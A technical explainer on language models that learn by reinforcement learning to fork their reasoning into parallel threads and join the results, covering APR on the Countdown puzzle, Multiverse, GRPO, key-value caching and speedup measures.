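# Language models trained by reinforcement learning to fork and join their own reasoning

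## What it means for a language model to fork and join its reasoning

Adaptive parallel reasoning lets a large language model split its reasoning into several streams of text, run them at the same time, and then continue from their results. Each stream is called a thread, splitting into threads is a fork, and bringing their results back together is a join. The terms "fork" and "join" come from parallel computing, where the pattern dates from the 1960s. Language models have long tackled problems in several parallel attempts, but a person used to decide in advance how many attempts to make and how to combine them. In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to teach a small model to make these choices itself, and larger systems soon followed.

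### Why long reasoning is slow

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on is P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × ..., where each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it.

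Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) explain what this means for the hardware in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*. A graphics processor (GPU) can process all of a prompt's tokens at once because they already exist. But the model has to write its output one token at a time, since work on token 501 cannot start until token 500 exists. During writing, the GPU spends its time fetching data from memory while much of its capacity for arithmetic sits idle, and adding more GPUs does little to produce token 501 sooner. Batching uses that idle capacity by computing the next token for several texts in one pass, since they all need the same model parameters. Parallel threads can be batched in the same way, so running four of them need not take four times as long as running one.

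Attention is the operation by which a model, at each position in a text, combines information from the current token and all earlier ones by taking a weighted average of their "value" vectors. The model computes each token's weight by comparing that token's "key" vector with the current token's "query" vector.

The key-value cache holds the key and value vectors that serving software keeps in GPU memory so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The cache grows with each token, and a token's entries depend on all the tokens before it, so the same word has different entries in different places.

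The cache is large. Kwon and colleagues calculate that it takes about 800 kilobytes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. *vToken* (2026), a later paper on managing this memory, gives a total of over 25 gigabytes for a model of the same size at 32,000 tokens.

Texts of that length are now common because models reason in writing, known as chain of thought, before they answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model rewarded mainly for correct answers wrote longer solutions as training went on, without being told to. Late in training, DeepSeek doubled the cap on each attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

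The waiting time grows in step with the length of the reasoning, and so does the space it takes up in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once. When a model abandons one approach for another, the failed attempt stays in its context, and enough failed attempts will fill the window before the model reaches an answer. *Adaptive parallel reasoning* (Xie and Lian, 2026), an overview of the field whose second author also co-led one of its main systems, adds that accuracy can suffer well before the window is full, because the model has to pick out what matters from a growing number of abandoned attempts. This problem is known as context rot.

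### What a fork and a join do

To fork, the model writes a special marker and a list of instructions, one for each new thread. A fairly simple program outside the model detects the marker, pauses the parent thread (the one that forked) and sends each instruction to the same model as a separate request. The child threads run in parallel, and in the usual design none has access to the others' text. Once every child has finished or reached its length limit, the program inserts their results into the parent's text, and the parent continues from there.

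Systems differ in what a thread receives at the fork and what it returns at the join. In Pan and colleagues' system, a child thread receives only the message its parent wrote for it and returns only a message of its own. *ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each thread all the text up to the fork and pastes the full text of every thread back in at the join. The model must then reread that text, but reading is fast for the reason given above. Other systems, including Multiverse, reuse the threads' caches directly, which requires changing how attention works.

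These choices determine which of the two problems a fork relieves. Running threads in parallel shortens the wait however they are joined. A fork saves space in the parent's context only if the threads return less text than they wrote. Neither choice reduces the total work, and the instructions and summaries add tokens. In any design, a thread cannot use a result that another thread is still working out. Forking therefore suits problems with separable parts, such as a proof by cases or a calculation that a second method can check.

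### Fixed votes, hand-built searches and learned forks

The simplest parallel method involves no coordination between lines of reasoning. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 independent solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% with no further training. The idea is that correct solutions tend to agree with each other more often than incorrect ones do. The method needs answers that a program can count, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it does not carry over directly to essays or proofs. Best-of-N, a closely related method, uses a separately trained verifier to score N solutions and selects the one with the highest score.

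Sampling of this kind is now standard practice, and *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026) identifies the computation it requires as the main limitation. The model generates each of the forty solutions without seeing the others, and many of them repeat the same steps. Voting doesn't shorten the wait either, because each sample is a complete solution and the vote can't happen until the slowest one finishes.

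Tree of thoughts replaces independent samples with a search. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, tested it on the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). They divided each game into three steps of one equation each. At each step, GPT-4 proposed possible next equations and rated each one's chance of leading to 24 as sure, maybe or impossible, and the program kept the best five. This solved 74% of 100 hard games, compared with 4% for ordinary chain of thought and 9% for a vote over 100 chains of thought. The gap arose because about 60% of the ordinary attempts had already gone wrong after the first equation, which a vote at the end cannot repair.

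However, the researchers designed the structure. They decided how large a step should be, how the model should propose and rate steps, and which search procedure to follow. For crosswords, they instead used steps of a few words and a search that follows one path deeply before backing up. Many related methods also depend on a designer, though some newer ones do so less. ParaThinker, for example, trains a model to write several lines of reasoning and then synthesise them, but always in those two stages. Hogwild! Inference lets parallel workers read each other's progress and divide the labour as they go, but it relies on prompting rather than training.

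With learned forking, the model's own output determines whether it forks, into how many threads, and with what instructions. Xie and Lian illustrate this with two problems, adding 25 and 42 and finding the smallest flat region in which a needle can turn through 180 degrees. A fixed scheme gives both the same number of threads. A model that controls its own forks can answer the sum directly, and on a harder problem it can give each thread a different task, which avoids much of the duplicated work in a vote. Trained systems vary in whether they actually adapt their forking to the problem in this way.

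### Counting the tokens

Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token opening, forks into three threads of 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and writes a 500-token conclusion after the join. The total is 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 + 500 = 10,500 tokens, which is a measure of the computation used. The waiting time depends on the critical path, also called token latency, which is the longest chain of tokens that must come one after another. The conclusion can't start until the longest thread finishes, so the critical path is 1,000 + 4,000 + 500 = 5,500 tokens. The acceleration ratio is the total divided by the critical path, here 10,500 / 5,500 ≈ 1.91.

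The length of the parent's final context depends on what the threads return at the join. If they return everything, the parent finishes with all 10,500 tokens in its context. If each returns only its last 100 tokens, written as a summary, the parent finishes with 1,800.

With three threads, the ratio was well below three, partly because the split was uneven and partly because 1,500 tokens stay sequential. The following table shows other ways to divide the 9,000 tokens of threaded work, with the same total.

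| Threads | Critical path | Acceleration ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 | 5,500 | 1.91 |
| 3 of 3,000 | 4,500 | 2.33 |
| 9 of 1,000 | 2,500 | 4.20 |
| 90 of 100 | 1,600 | 6.56 |

However finely the model divides the work, the ratio cannot exceed 10,500 / 1,500 = 7. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a fraction p of a task runs s times faster and the rest does not change, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

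1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

In the first row, p is 9,000 / 10,500, or about 0.857, and s is 9,000 / 4,000 = 2.25, which gives 1.91 again. As s grows without limit, the formula approaches 1 / (1 − p), which is 7. Lian and colleagues use the law to explain their results, and say that uneven threads and the overhead of managing them also limit the speedup.

The acceleration ratio compares a run's total tokens with its own critical path, so it doesn't measure the gain over ordinary sequential reasoning. If a sequential model would have solved the same problem in 6,000 tokens, forking cut the wait by a factor of only 1.09 and used 75% more tokens. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, Lian and colleagues report a ratio of 1.25 within their model's own runs, but a gain of 1.14 in critical path over a sequential model trained on the same problems. However, they call total tokens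 divided by critical path "self-parallelism speedup" and use "acceleration ratio" for one minus the inverse of that figure, which would be 0.48 in the example above.

### How a model learns to fork

Training involves supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives example texts, and each update makes their tokens more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program scores them, and each update makes the tokens of good attempts more probable and those of bad attempts less probable. One complete attempt is called a rollout. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer and is typically 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Process supervision instead scores each step of the reasoning, but it needs a second model that can judge the steps.

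Most of the systems that fork use some version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Any such method needs a baseline, because a reward of 1 means little on a problem that the model always solves. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains another model of similar size to predict the expected reward. GRPO dispenses with it, samples a group of rollouts on the same problem and uses their average. The advantage of a rollout, which sets the direction and strength of the update, is

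advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If a model produces four rollouts on one problem and only the first is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. If the first rollout contained a fork, the fork becomes more probable, and so does everything else in that rollout, including a thread that contributed nothing. The useful parts are reinforced more than the rest only over many problems. The full method also limits how far a single update can move the model.

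When all four rollouts are correct, the formula gives each an advantage of zero, because every reward equals the mean. This is true even if one of them forked and finished in half the time, since an outcome reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. A designer who wants speed has to reward it separately.

GRPO also cannot reinforce something that no rollout contains. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model using only reinforcement learning, without demonstrations, and habits such as rechecking earlier steps appeared unprompted. Those habits consist of ordinary sentences, which a model trained on a great deal of human writing will sometimes produce by chance. But a fork marker is an invented symbol with a strict format, and pre-trained models have not been trained to use it. The R1-Zero run involved about 5.3 million rollouts (512 per step for 10,400 steps). If a model forked an average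 of once in ten million rollouts, a run of that size would more likely than not contain no forks to reward.

Training therefore usually starts with imitation. Pan and colleagues had a conventional search program write the demonstrations; Lian and colleagues had a larger language model rewrite ordinary solutions into threaded form. A model trained only by imitation would copy the demonstrations' pattern of forks, good or bad. The reinforcement learning that follows lets it try other patterns. Researchers dispute how much the imitation stage teaches. Xie and Lian found that without this stage, base models did not follow instructions well enough to produce parallel threads, but they leave open whether the demonstrations give a model a new ability or only a notation for one it already has.

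## Adaptive Parallel Reasoning on a number puzzle

Pan and colleagues introduced Adaptive Parallel Reasoning (APR) in April 2025 and published it later that year at the Conference on Language Modeling. Xie and Lian have since used the name for the whole field, and they call the original system "the APR method". The original model is tiny and solves only one kind of number puzzle, so it took little compute to train a second model that doesn't fork for comparison, and to measure separately what imitation and reinforcement learning contributed.

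### Countdown and Stream of Search

Countdown is a more general form of the Game of 24. The player must combine four given numbers to reach a target by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. For the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 8 and the target 10, one solution is (8 − 6) × (4 + 1).

A program can solve the puzzle by choosing two numbers and an operation, replacing the pair with the result, and repeating until one number is left. It has six possible pairs to choose from at the first step, three at the second and one at the last, with four operations each time. If it subtracts and divides in only one order, that makes 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths. The program may have to try many paths that fail before it finds a solution, though checking a solution is quick.

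Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a language model to write out this search, including the dead ends. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives the example of making 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The search first multiplies 2 by 5, which makes 10 but leaves the 3 unused, and adding or subtracting the 3 gives 13 or 7. It goes back to the start and multiplies 2 by 3, leaving 5 and 6, which make 11 or 1. On the third try it adds 2 and 3 to get 5, then adds the remaining 5 to reach 10.

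Gandhi and colleagues used conventional search programs to generate 500,000 traces of this kind. Some programs used depth-first search, which follows one line of calculation to its end before trying another, and others used breadth-first search, which extends several lines one step at a time. Only 57% of the traces reached the target. A model with 250 million parameters trained on these traces still solved 51% of new puzzles, while an identical model trained on 500,000 correct solutions without the search steps solved 26%.

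The drawback is length. The model had a context window of 4,096 tokens, and the search for a five-number puzzle can run to 60,000.

### One run from spawn to join

In APR, the model forks by writing a spawn operation with a list of messages for the children. A child ends by writing a join operation with a message for the parent.

One of Pan and colleagues' examples has the numbers 22, 26, 31 and 53 and the target 27. In a simplified run, the parent tries a few first moves and sends two of them to children in separate messages. The first message contains the step 53 − 31 = 22 and the remaining numbers 22, 22 and 26. The second contains 53 − 26 = 27 and the remaining numbers 22, 27 and 31. Both children start work at the same time, each using only its own message.

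The first child divides 22 by 22 to get 1, then adds it to 26 to reach 27. The second child starts with a 27 but must also use the 22 and the 31, and no way of doing so gives 27. The first child's join message contains the three steps that worked, while the second child returns no solution path. The parent then writes out the answer.

The parent's context therefore contains the starting points it handed over and their results, but not the calculations in between. A failed 2,000-token search adds little to that context beyond the message that launched it. The child writes its own return message, which could misdescribe its work, but in Countdown one line of arithmetic is enough to expose a false solution.

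### Training by imitation, then by reward

The model has a context window of 4,096 tokens and 228 million parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into vectors. Pan and colleagues trained it from scratch, without ordinary text. It first learned to imitate 500,000 traces that a search program had generated with spawn and join operations already in them.

The researchers wanted the program to fork at promising points in the search, but they found it hard to write a reliable test for identifying those points. Instead, they had the program fork at random 10% of the time and left it to reinforcement learning to find better places. The demonstrations therefore taught the model how to fork, but not where it would be useful. In the demonstrations, only the parent forks, and each child searches alone.

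For comparison, the researchers trained a model of the same design on sequential traces. They improved on Stream of Search by mixing depth-first and breadth-first search within a single trace, which raised accuracy from 49.5% to 57.3%. They call this stronger baseline SoS+.

Adaptive Parallel Reasoning also trained versions of the forking model that take the number of children as an input. Requesting between zero and ten children roughly controlled how much computation the model used.

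Reinforcement learning came next, using GRPO with a reward for a correct solution and no penalty for using more tokens or threads. Each of the 150 training steps used 64 puzzles with five attempts at each, for a total of 48,000 attempts.

### Accuracy at equal window, tokens and waiting time

| Held equal | Forking model | Sequential model |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 4,096 tokens per thread | 83.4% | 60.0% |
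| About 20,000 total tokens | 80.1% | 66.6% (vote over seven attempts) |
| About 5 seconds per puzzle | 75.2% | 57.3% |

The first row gives the results after reinforcement learning and has the largest gap, but this comparison limits only the length of each thread, not the total tokens per puzzle. After training, the forking model used an average of 8.2 children and 1,796 tokens per thread, or roughly 16,500 tokens per puzzle. The sequential model could use at most 4,096. The comparison shows that forking lets a model use more tokens than fit in a small context window, which is useful, but it doesn't show that forking makes better use of computation.

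Pan and colleagues tested whether better demonstrations would improve the sequential model. APR's search program considered up to 15 options at each step and the sequential one only five, so they raised the sequential program's limit to 15. The program solved more puzzles, but its traces became too long for the context window, and the accuracy of the model trained on them fell from 57.3% to 50.9%. Training only on correct traces that fit in the window gave 56.5%. The window evidently limited the sequential model.

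The second row is better evidence that dividing the work helps, because it compares the models before reinforcement learning and gives the sequential model enough separate attempts to use a similar number of tokens. Checking those attempts would work better than voting on them, since a program can check any Countdown solution. If a puzzle counts as solved when at least one of eight attempts is right, the sequential model reaches 68.4% at about 24,000 tokens, still 11.7 points behind the parallel model. This is probably because independent attempts duplicate each other's work.

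With fewer than about 4,000 tokens in total, the sequential model does better than the parallel one, because messages and coordination leave too few tokens for the search.

For the third row, the researchers used a server with eight GPUs, running the main thread on one and the child threads on the other seven. A sequential model has no child threads to run on those seven, so APR used much more hardware for the same wait. This is worthwhile if the extra GPUs would otherwise be idle, but less clearly so on a busy server, where they could be answering other requests. APR's critical path rarely exceeded 2,500 tokens, while the sequential model's approached 3,000.

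### What reinforcement learning changed

Reinforcement learning raised APR's accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4%. The average number of child threads rose from 6.1 to 8.2 and the average thread length from 1,471 to 1,796 tokens, so total tokens grew by 52.5%. The sequential model improved much less, from 57.3% to 60.0%, with 20.9% more tokens. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to the context window, which left the sequential model little room to expand. Their training settings may also have contributed. GRPO penalizes drift from the model that imitation produced, and they made this penalty ten times stronger for the sequential model to keep training stable.

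APR's gain could come from the model learning to search more or to search better, for instance by giving its children more promising starting points. To separate these explanations, Pan and colleagues instructed the model to use ten children, the maximum, both before and after reinforcement learning. They repeated the test at several temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0 it always picks the most probable one, and at 1.0 it draws from its full range of probabilities.

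| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APR, free choice, before | 75.5% | 74.9% | 67.8% |
| APR, free choice, after | 83.4% | 81.3% | 76.4% |
| APR, ten children, before | 83.2% | 83.8% | 80.1% |
| APR, ten children, after | 83.3% | 83.8% | 81.9% |
| Sequential, before | 57.3% | 52.0% | 48.1% |
| Sequential, after | 60.0% | 59.1% | 58.1% |

When the model was forced to use ten children, its accuracy at temperature 0 was 83.2% before reinforcement learning and 83.3% after it. Thread lengths hardly changed either. If the model had learned to pick better starting points or search more cleverly from each one, it should have solved more puzzles with the same number of children. With ten children, the model that had only imitated random forks did as well as the fully trained model did when it chose the number itself. The researchers could therefore have got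 almost the entire gain by setting the number of children to ten, without reinforcement learning.

Among five attempts at the same puzzle, those with more children cover more of the search and are more likely to be correct. GRPO therefore reinforces large forks, and the reward includes no penalty for extra children.

At temperature 1.0, accuracy with ten children did rise, from 80.1% to 81.9%, and the sequential model gained ten points, compared with under three at temperature 0. Reinforcement learning may have made the models more consistent in choosing tokens they already favoured. This would prevent some errors when tokens are drawn at random, but add little when the model always picks the most likely token.

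The control also has a weakness because it sets the budget at the maximum. With ten children, even a careless selection of starting points will cover much of the promising ground, so the benefit of a better selection is harder to detect. Forcing three children both before and after training would be a more sensitive test. The training was also short, with under 1% of the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run. The results are good evidence that this particular training raised accuracy by using more computation, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can't teach a model to fork well.

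### How far the puzzle generalises

Gandhi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can improve the search itself, even on Countdown. After further training with rewards for correct answers, their model solved about 6% more of the test puzzles and examined fewer partial calculations before reaching a solution.

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, found a larger effect in a sequential model with just 17 million parameters. After GRPO, the model solved nearly 70% of 200 test puzzles within 4,096 tokens, compared with 57% for the search program whose traces it had imitated. GRPO also reduced the overlap between the puzzles that the model and the program solved with the same number of mistakes, which indicates that the model had moved away from the program's strategy.

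Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, started with models pretrained on ordinary text. They removed every solution of the form A/B + C, and its four-number extensions, from the training puzzles and then applied GRPO. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to solve puzzles with these forms. Before GRPO, it could write such expressions but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, so reinforcement learning seems to have taught it when to use them.

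None of these models could fork. With forking, a model can earn the same reward more easily by starting more children, which may be why APR's search became wider but not more skillful. However, Pan and colleagues' own sequential model gained far less from GRPO than Qin and colleagues' did, so training details also matter.

The puzzles may also make a simple search look better than it is. According to Park and colleagues, the usual way of generating Countdown puzzles, which Gandhi and colleagues followed, produces puzzles solved mostly by addition and subtraction. Multiplication and division each appear only about a tenth as often as addition or subtraction, because their results fall within the permitted range about 5% of the time, compared with about 50% for the other two. Pan and colleagues built on the same set-up, so their accuracy figures may mainly reflect performance on puzzles with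 easier solutions.

Countdown is also unusually well suited to forking. A solution takes only three operations, there are many possible first moves, and each child can explore its share without the others' results. Qin and colleagues compared Countdown with hard Sudoku, where about 20 of the 81 cells start filled in. On each puzzle, they gave the same amount of computation to a model that searches sequentially and to one that samples many complete solutions in parallel. Parallel sampling did better on Countdown, but sequential search did better on Sudoku. They attribute the difference largely to depth, since a Sudoku solution is a chain of some 60 placements and a long search benefits more from being able to go back and correct a mistake. Their parallel attempts were independent samples, with no parent to divide the work, so the result is only indirect evidence about APR. Still, it makes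 it risky to assume that the gains on Countdown would carry over to problems with long chains of dependent steps.

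## Multiverse: keeping branches apart and merging them inside the model

In June 2025, two months after APR, *Multiverse* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2025) brought forking to competition mathematics and graduate-level science with a 32-billion-parameter model, Multiverse-32B. The model learned to fork purely by imitation, and the paper left reinforcement learning to future work. Later systems that do use reinforcement learning reuse parts of Multiverse. ThreadWeaver (Lian and colleagues) follows its text format, one version of the model in *Parallel-R1* (2025) adapts its way of keeping threads apart, and *Native Parallel Reasoner* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on its attention and its serving software.

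Yang and colleagues criticise APR because a child returns only a short message, so the parent loses the reasoning behind it. They call Multiverse's merge "lossless" because the parent can attend to every token its threads wrote. As a result, a fork saves no space in the parent's context.

### Map, process and reduce

Multiverse takes its structure from MapReduce, a 2004 method for splitting a large computing job across many machines and combining the results. In one of Multiverse's training examples, the problem is to count the fractions between 0 and 1, in lowest terms, whose numerator and denominator multiply to 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The solution counts how many times each prime number divides 20!, and each count is independent of the others.

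In the map stage, the model writes a tag that opens a parallel block, then a goal (find the exponents of the primes in 20!) and a numbered list of tasks, one per prime. In the process stage, the serving software counts the tasks and starts a thread for each. Thread 1 adds 10 + 5 + 2 + 1 and gets 18 for the prime 2, thread 2 adds 6 + 2 and gets 8 for the prime 3, and so on. In the reduce stage, after all the threads have finished, the model writes a conclusion that gives the exponents of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 as 18, 8, 4, 2 and 1, closes the block and continues sequentially.

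The exponents don't affect the answer, so the steps that compute them are unnecessary, even though those steps are independent of each other. All the copies of a prime must go into either the numerator or the denominator, so only the number of primes up to 20 matters. There are eight, which gives 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide them. Half of these make a fraction below 1, so the answer is 128.

Each thread receives all the text up to the fork, including the full task list, and starts with its own task number. Yang, An and colleagues explain in slides for a seminar on *Multiverse* that without the different task numbers, the threads would just be repeated samples from the same starting text.

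A thread can also fork again. Yang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited hardware, nested forks can solve a version of the satisfiability problem in linear time. The problem is to determine whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. If each fork tries both values of one variable, n levels of forks cover all 2ⁿ combinations. The waiting time grows linearly with n, but the total work still grows exponentially.

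### Parallel structure in ordinary reasoning

To support the claim in its subtitle, *Your Language Models Secretly Decide How to Parallelize and Merge Generation*, Multiverse examines reasoning traces from s1K-1.1, a collection of 1,000 difficult questions with solutions by existing models. It looks for steps that a model wrote one after another even though they didn't depend on each other. Such steps appeared in 99% of the traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 97% of those by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, about seven times per trace.

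*Multiverse* distinguishes collective branches, which all contribute to the result, from selective branches, such as rival methods, of which only some may contribute. Collective branches made up about 79% of the branches in R1's traces and 90% in Gemini's. These shares depend on the problems and probably on how the branches are labelled. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, *Parason* (2026) found that competing attempts accounted for more than half of the parallelizable steps for every model it examined.

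According to the seminar slides, another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the labelling, so the figures depend on which steps it classified as independent. They also don't measure how much time forking could save, because a trace may contain seven small independent calculations and still consist mostly of steps that have to come in order.

Yang and colleagues ran two further tests, both with negative results. In the first, they described the permitted parallel structures to R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked the models to use them while solving the same questions. The models wrote about 90% fewer explicit parallel blocks than their ordinary traces implicitly contained. In the second, they trained a small classifier on the internal activations of three open models to predict whether a parallel block was about to start. It did about as well as random guessing.

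Multiverse concludes that models produce parallel structure from patterns in their training text without recognising it, which fits poorly with "secretly decide" in the paper's subtitle. But the first test may partly measure how well models follow an unfamiliar format. The second used only the models' final layer, so it could have missed a signal in an earlier layer or one that a small classifier can't extract. Together, the tests are good evidence that prompting alone isn't enough, but weaker evidence about what the models represent internally.

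### Turning sequential solutions into training data

Since the models wouldn't write parallel traces when asked, Yang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro convert existing ones in five steps:

1. It divides a trace into steps and substeps and summarises each in a line.
2. It finds neighbouring steps that can run in parallel. If step B uses a result from step A, the two can't be in separate threads of the same block.
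3. It marks the parallel groups in the summary.
4. It replaces each summary line with the corresponding original text.
5. It writes a task list and a conclusion for each block, then rewrites the threads so that each makes sense alone. This removes words like "similarly" and any mention of another thread's contents.

The fourth step needed the most supervision, because language models tend to skip sentences when they copy long passages. A program compares the copy with the original and counts the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. If the count exceeds 20% of the longer text's length, Gemini has to try again. This check runs before the rewriting in the fifth step, so it can't catch errors introduced there. A second program then checks that the tags form a valid structure.

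The result was Multiverse-1K, a set of 1,000 parallel traces. Wu and colleagues object that such data forces sequential reasoning into a parallel format and limits the student to its teacher's way of dividing problems. A thread's text may also benefit from something the original model worked out in an earlier step, even if the rewriting removed every explicit reference to it.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, for eight passes through the data, which took three hours on eight GPUs. Training started with the sequential versions of the traces and gradually moved to the parallel ones. According to the slides, the model performed better with this mixture.

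### Hiding the threads from one another

A training trace is a single sequence in which thread 2 comes after thread 1. With ordinary attention, the model would learn to write thread 2 with access to thread 1's text, which doesn't exist yet when the threads run in parallel.

Multiverse fixes this with an attention mask. When the model processes token i, the weight it gives to token j is proportional to

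exp(score(i, j) + M(i, j)),

where the score comes from comparing token i's query with token j's key. The mask value M is 0 if token i may use token j and −∞ if it may not, and since exp(−∞) is 0, a hidden token has no influence. An ordinary language model hides only later tokens. Multiverse also hides the tokens of every other thread in the same block, then makes all of them visible again for the conclusion.

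Position numbers need a similar change. Each token needs a number for its place in the text because the score depends partly on how far apart two tokens are. Thread 2 would normally start where thread 1 ended, but that position isn't known yet when both threads start together. Multiverse therefore gives every thread in a block the same starting position. The table shows a fork with two threads of different lengths.

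| Part | Tokens | Ordinary positions | Multiverse positions | Text it can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text up to the fork | 100 | 1–100 | 1–100 | Its own earlier tokens |
| Thread 1 | 30 | 101–130 | 101–130 | Text up to the fork, thread 1 |
| Thread 2 | 50 | 131–180 | 101–150 | Text up to the fork, thread 2 |
| Conclusion | 20 | 181–200 | 151–170 | Everything above |

The conclusion continues from the end of the longest thread. If it continued from the end of thread 1, at 131, the last 20 tokens of thread 2 would have position numbers equal to or higher than that of the conclusion's first token, although the model had already written them. *Parallel-R1* describes a version of the scheme in which each thread has its own range of positions, with no overlap.

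### Stitching the caches or reading the text again

The mask also lets the software join threads without recomputing anything. In Multiverse, a thread's key and value vectors depend only on that thread and the text before the fork. The model has learned to write conclusions from such vectors, so the software can reuse them unchanged. In an ordinary model, the vectors of thread 2 would also depend on thread 1, so vectors computed while the threads ran separately would be wrong for the combined text.

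Yang and colleagues built their software on SGLang, a program for serving language models that already lets requests that begin with the same text share the cache for that text. At the join, their version combines the lists of memory addresses where the threads' cached vectors are stored. The vectors don't move, and the model continues as if they belonged to one sequence.

This requires custom software, and the finished threads' caches have to remain in memory until the slowest thread is done. A busy server normally frees memory by evicting cached data that no active request is using. Xie and Lian point out that another request could trigger this while a finished thread is waiting, forcing the server to recompute the lost data. The documentation for Multiverse4FM's *Multiverse Engine*, the team's public code, says the engine can't yet move cached data out of memory and reload it. It recommends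 running at most 50 requests at once to keep results correct, and setting a time limit because the model might keep opening forks inside forks without end. Wu and colleagues later fixed memory corruption and faulty token counts in the engine so it could support reinforcement learning.

The merged sequence is also unlike anything in the model's pretraining. Two tokens can have the same position number, and the tokens of thread 2 carry no information from thread 1, although both threads precede the conclusion. Xie and Lian say that a model needs extensive training to adapt to this, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. They trained Multiverse-32B on 1,000 examples for three hours, and it matched a sequential model trained on the same material.

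The alternative is to join the threads' text and have the model process it again, as Lian and colleagues do with an unmodified engine. The model uses ordinary attention and positions, as it would for any other text, so each thread's vectors now reflect the threads before it. The first thread directly follows the text before the fork, so a standard server can often reuse the first thread's cache and reprocess only the others. In the example above, that leaves 50 tokens. Reprocessing takes longer when the later threads are long, but Lian and colleagues found that it wasn't a bottleneck in their experiments.

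Rereading therefore looks like the better choice for most purposes, because it takes only a little more computation and needs much simpler software. Benchmark scores don't show which join gives better reasoning, because the two teams trained different base models on different data.

### Accuracy and speed

Yang and colleagues compared Multiverse-32B with a sequential model that they trained on the same traces without the tags, task lists and conclusions. They tested both models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME math competitions, the 500 math problems in MATH500, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

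| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | 15.8% | 10.4% | 80.4% | 47.0% |
| Sequential model, same traces | 54.6% | 45.0% | 92.8% | 61.6% |
| Multiverse-32B | 53.8% | 45.8% | 91.8% | 60.7% |
| Multiverse-32B's acceleration ratio | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

The large gains over the original model come from imitating R1's long reasoning, since the sequential model has them too. Forking made almost no difference to accuracy. Each AIME score covers eight attempts at each of 30 problems, so Multiverse-32B got two fewer of the 240 attempts right than the sequential model on AIME 2024 and two more on AIME 2025.

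The recipe can also lower accuracy when the starting model is stronger. Wu and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a newer and much smaller model, and the model's average accuracy over eight benchmarks fell from 63.7% to 50.1%. Forking is probably not the only cause, because sequential imitation on their own data also lowered the average, to 58.2%.

Multiverse scored slightly higher than the sequential model when Yang and colleagues limited both to the same critical path, between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. Its threads let it write more within that limit, so it scored 2.23% higher on GPQA Diamond and 1.51% higher on MATH500. With the full 32,000-token context, it scored slightly lower on both.

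The acceleration ratios show that only a small part of the reasoning ran in parallel, even when the prompt asked the model to think "in parallel". Without those words, the ratio on AIME dropped to about 1.05, which the researchers attribute partly to a shortage of long training examples.

Some forks also divide the work badly. The paper shows two of the model's outputs for a problem about counting routes across a grid. In one, the first thread counts the routes that start horizontally and the second counts those that start vertically. Each finds 147, and the conclusion adds them to get 294. In the other, the first thread only counts the segments in a route, while the second, whose task is to list the possible patterns, works out the total of 294 by itself.

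The researchers advertise a speed-up of up to 2× in time per generated token. Most answers had an acceleration ratio between 1.0 and 1.3, with an average speed-up of 18.5%. A few with more parallel work reached 2.1×. In a test with outputs of 4,000 tokens, the speed-up for a given ratio held steady as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 1 to 128. Wu and colleagues later measured 1.3 to 2.4 times as many tokens per second as a sequential model, depending on the benchmark.

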